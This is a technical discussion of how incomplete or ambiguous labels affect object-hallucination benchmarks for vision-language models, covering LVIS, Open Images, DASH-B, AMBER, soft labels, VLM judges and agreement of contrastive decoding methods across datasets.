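Two large datasets, LVIS and Open Images, record which objects have been confirmed absent from an image. LVIS, which Gupta, Dollár and Girshick introduced in 2019, reuses COCO's photographs but has more than a thousand categories, too many to check in every image, so its annotators look for each category in only some of the images. In Open Images, a classifier suggests labels and people confirm or reject them. In both datasets, a category can therefore be confirmed present in an image, confirmed absent, or unknown.

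In an invented example, annotators have confirmed that a photograph of a park contains a person, a dog and a bench, and that it contains no car. Nobody has looked for a chair, a handbag or a clock. Two models describe the photograph:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed present | person, dog, bench | person, dog |
| Confirmed absent | none | car |
| Unknown | chair | handbag, clock |
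| **Hallucination rate, unknown counted as absent** | 1/4 = 25% | 3/5 = 60% |
| **Hallucination rate, unknown left out** | 0/3 = 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| **Possible range** | 0% to 25% | 20% to 60% |

If a caption names $c$ objects that are confirmed present, $h$ that are confirmed absent and $x$ that are unknown, the range is:

$$\frac{h}{c+h+x} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{h+x}{c+h+x}$$

Model A looks better under both scoring rules, but the ranges overlap. If the chair is absent and the handbag and clock are present, Model A's true rate is 25% and Model B's is 20%. Leaving out unknown objects also means that a model can name absent objects from unchecked categories without penalty. Reports of such a score should therefore include the share of named objects whose status is known, here 75% for Model A and 60% for Model B.

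Yes/no tests don't have this problem, because they can limit their questions to confirmed categories. How those categories were chosen still affects difficulty. In Open Images, many confirmed absences are objects that a classifier rated as likely, so questions about them are harder than questions about random absent objects. People can also overlook an object they were asked to find. Penquitt and colleagues point out that neither dataset explicitly models annotators' uncertainty, so a teddy bear still has to be labeled as either a bear or not a bear.

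### DASH-B

DASH-B, a set of yes/no questions introduced in *DASH*, pairs images with objects that two people agreed were absent. Neuhaus and Hein, who later made RePOPE, built it with Maximilian Augustin by searching for images that mislead models:

1. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a VLM report the object, without mentioning the object itself. In a second version of the search, an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures and adjusted them until a VLM was likely to say "yes" and an object detector was likely to find nothing.
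2. For each description or picture, they retrieved 20 similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images.
3. They removed every photograph in which the detector, OWLv2, found even weak signs of the object, and kept those for which the VLM still said "yes".
4. They searched for more photographs like these and filtered them in the same way.

The search used three VLMs: PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. For DASH-B, the researchers kept images that also misled Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, chose 70 objects, and had two people verify each image. This left 1,341 images without the object, to which they added the same number with it. (They give the total as 2,642, although two sets of 1,341 make 2,682.)

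The human check was necessary. In a sample of 3,800 images that had passed the detector's filter for PaliGemma, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. These rates are much lower than the 25.5% and 22.6% among PaliGemma's false positives on POPE, but without the human check, some correct answers would still be marked as hallucinations.

The table gives results for four models from 2024 and early 2025. The second column follows from the accuracy if the two halves are the same size.

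| Model | DASH-B accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects rejected, DASH-B | Absent objects rejected, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9% | 97% | 40.9% | 97.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 98% | 44.8% | 94.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 90% | 60.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 96% | 76.7% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's POPE figure covers only the 77.5% of images for which it gave a valid reply. PaliGemma2-3B rejects more absent objects than any other model on POPE, but fewer than any other on DASH-B. DASH-B's correct labels explain only part of this difference, because its images are also much harder. The way the images were selected may also have put PaliGemma2-3B at a disadvantage, since its predecessor was one of the models used to find them.

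DASH-B does not measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because a model that shares weaknesses with Qwen2-VL or Llama 3.2-VL will do worse than one with different weaknesses, even if both make the same number of mistakes on everyday photographs. It also can't score a full caption, since it has only one verified object per image.

Checking that objects are really absent can change how well a mitigation method appears to work. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma to say "no" to misleading images from their search, none of them in DASH-B, and "yes" to images containing the objects. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE. Wrong labels in POPE may have contributed to the fall. The training teaches a model to say "no" when an image shows only things that resemble or accompany an object, but POPE marks a model wrong for correctly denying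 that a scooter is a motorcycle. Rescoring both versions of PaliGemma on RePOPE would test this explanation.

### AMBER's annotations

AMBER, a hallucination test from 2023, uses its own labels instead of COCO's. Its annotators listed by hand the objects visible in each of 1,004 images, along with absent objects that a model might hallucinate from the scene. However, when AMBER scores a description, it counts any mentioned object from its vocabulary as hallucinated if the object is not on the list of visible objects. If the annotators overlooked an object, a correct mention of it is therefore counted as a hallucination, as in CHAIR.

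Wang and Lai provide indirect evidence about these labels. They had an AI judge check the nouns in models' captions of 100 AMBER images without seeing the labels. Of 20 words that AMBER labels as absent, the judge marked 4 as present. Wang and Lai think the judge may have been too lenient, which would make their own hallucination counts too low. But the annotators could equally have missed the four objects, and a person would have to look at the images to find out. With only 20 words, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

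A second comparison points to a larger disagreement. AMBER's official script counts 1,034 hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of the 1,004 images, or about one per image. Two runs of the judge checked captions for 500 of these images and agreed that only 159 objects from AMBER's vocabulary were absent, or about one for every three images. This gap is a good reason for people to audit the flagged words, but it is not an estimate of AMBER's error rate, because the two counts follow different rules and the judge's runs reached no shared verdict on 24% of all the nouns they checked.

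### Soft labels for a teddy bear

People can disagree about whether a teddy bear is a "bear", even after a perfect search of the image. Suppose 11 people look at a photograph of a teddy bear and answer the question "Is there a bear in the image?" Six say yes and five say no. A soft label records this split as a probability of presence, $p = 6/11 \approx 0.55$. POPE would store either "yes" or "no", and RePOPE would drop the question.

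POPE's metrics need only a small change to use such labels. A "yes" adds $p$ to the true positives and $1-p$ to the false positives. A "no" adds $1-p$ to the true negatives and $p$ to the false negatives. Precision, recall and F1 then follow from the usual formulas. For the teddy bear, "yes" counts as 0.55 of a correct answer and "no" as 0.45, so a model loses only 0.09 for using the less common definition, instead of the full point it would lose under POPE. No model can score more than 0.55 on this question, so accuracy should be reported next to the highest possible total, which is found by adding up the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ for each question.

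Soft labels can also score a model's confidence. Penquitt and colleagues compare a detector's probabilities with the annotators' votes using one minus the total variation distance. With only two answers, this measure is:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - |q - p|$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability of "yes". A model that is 60% sure there is a bear scores 0.95, and one that is 99% sure scores 0.56. For objects they had located correctly, the six detectors tested on COCO were still an average distance of 25% to 75% from the human votes.

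Soft labels have their own errors. With 11 votes, a 6–5 split is compatible with a true share between about 28% and 79%. Penquitt and colleagues collected 11 more votes for ambiguous objects, which narrows the range to between about 35% and 73%. They also corrected only partly for annotators' bias towards the suggested category. For COCO's animals, suggesting a category raised its share of the votes by 4.5 percentage points, and the correction removed about a fifth of that.

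Experts' judgements of COCO objects agreed with the soft labels on average. The suggested category had a mean probability of 0.74 when the experts considered it clearly correct, 0.42 when they were unsure and 0.17 when they considered it wrong. The standard deviations were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.19, so many individual labels were far from these means.

A vote also doesn't distinguish between people who missed an object and people who define it differently. If only two of 11 people notice a real bear behind some trees, $p$ is 0.18, and a model that correctly reports the bear gets little credit because the other nine people missed it. A test could handle this by having people mark where they see the object, showing that spot to the others, and asking them to vote again.

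Penquitt and colleagues' votes are about individual boxes, so converting them into image-level labels requires deciding how to combine the boxes. If a photograph shows three teddy bears, each with a 0.55 probability of being a bear, treating the votes as independent gives a 91% chance of at least one bear. But the probability should stay near 0.55, because all three boxes raise the same doubt about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Missed objects also remain a problem, since an object that nobody boxed has no votes.

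### Relabelling by detectors and VLM judges

Automatic relabelling takes little human effort, but its errors are not random. The earlier comparison with Grounding DINO showed that a detector can find nearly all of COCO's annotation errors only by flagging a very large number of correct annotations. Penquitt and colleagues tested three methods designed to find label errors, and the best had an F1 of 31% on COCO, compared with 44% for ranking a detector's unmatched detections by confidence. Some of these methods had done well on artificial errors, so good results on randomly altered labels are weak evidence that a method will find real errors.

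A VLM judge can take context and word meaning into account, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *DASH* searched for images in which LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral reported an absent object, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna made the same mistake in about two thirds of them. By comparison, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answered "yes" to only 4% of POPE's random "no" questions. The two models have different language models but share a vision encoder, the component that processes the image.

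If the judge model's errors were independent of the other model's, it would mistake about 4 in 100 hallucinations for missing labels. On these images, it would do so for about 67 in 100. This is close to a worst case, because the images were chosen to mislead models systematically, and a few of them do contain the object.

Models from other families are safer judges, but their errors are not independent of those of the three source models. Llama 3.2-VL reported the absent object in 11% of the images that had misled the source models, and Qwen2-VL did so in 18% to 19%. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL did hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter version, so a larger version of the same model is not necessarily a better judge.

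Running the same judge twice does not solve the problem either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. In Wang and Lai's check of 500 AMBER images, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 96% of the nouns for which both gave a clear verdict, but this measures only consistency. DASH-B could supply the confirmed absent objects that Wang and Lai's check of COCO images lacked. GPT-4o-mini, for example, would wrongly confirm 23% of DASH-B's absent objects as present. A judge is most useful for choosing which labels people should check first, and people should also check a random sample of the labels it accepts.

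### Agreement across datasets

The CONCOR results are the clearest example of a finding that holds on several datasets. Chen and colleagues ran the four contrastive decoding methods with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 200 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the mean margin, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | COCO | Open Images | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvisC | 3.354 (79.2%) | 3.439 (83.5%) | 2.753 (69.2%) |
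| SID | 1.102 (73.0%) | 1.431 (78.1%) | 1.096 (68.4%) |
| ICD | 0.382 (69.9%) | 0.424 (73.8%) | 0.345 (59.7%) |
| Unmodified | – (65.6%) | – (68.4%) | – (54.6%) |
| VCD | −0.084 (63.6%) | −0.055 (67.3%) | −0.114 (53.7%) |

The order is the same on all three, by margin and by accuracy. This makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of COCO, such as its definition of "TV", produced the result. It does less to rule out errors that the datasets share. Let $d$ be the true difference between two methods. The difference measured on dataset $k$ is then:

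$$\hat{d}_k = d + s + e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error specific to that dataset, and $s$ is the error common to all datasets. Averaging over more datasets reduces the effect of $e_k$ but leaves $s$ unchanged. Annotators tend to overlook small and half-hidden objects, so a method that avoids naming such objects could gain an undeserved advantage on every dataset.

Using Open Images does not remove the shared error, because Chen and colleagues' general procedure draws the wrong options from all categories without a "present" label, including those not confirmed absent. Drawing them only from confirmed absences would remove most of the errors due to missed objects. Finding the same ranking of models on such a test would be stronger evidence than finding it on a fourth dataset with incomplete labels.

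Missed objects probably don't explain the ranking by margin, because they change the margins too little. The ranking by accuracy is less certain, because AvisC leads SID by only 0.8 percentage points on Objects365.

The methods rank differently on AMBER, where SID did best and AvisC did slightly worse than the unmodified model, but the task is also different. In a full description, each word influences the next. When Chen and colleagues had the unmodified model continue descriptions begun by each method, the hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3% after AvisC's openings, the largest increase among the four methods. The different ranking could therefore come from the task, the labels or both. Scoring the same descriptions against human-checked labels would show how much is due to the labels.
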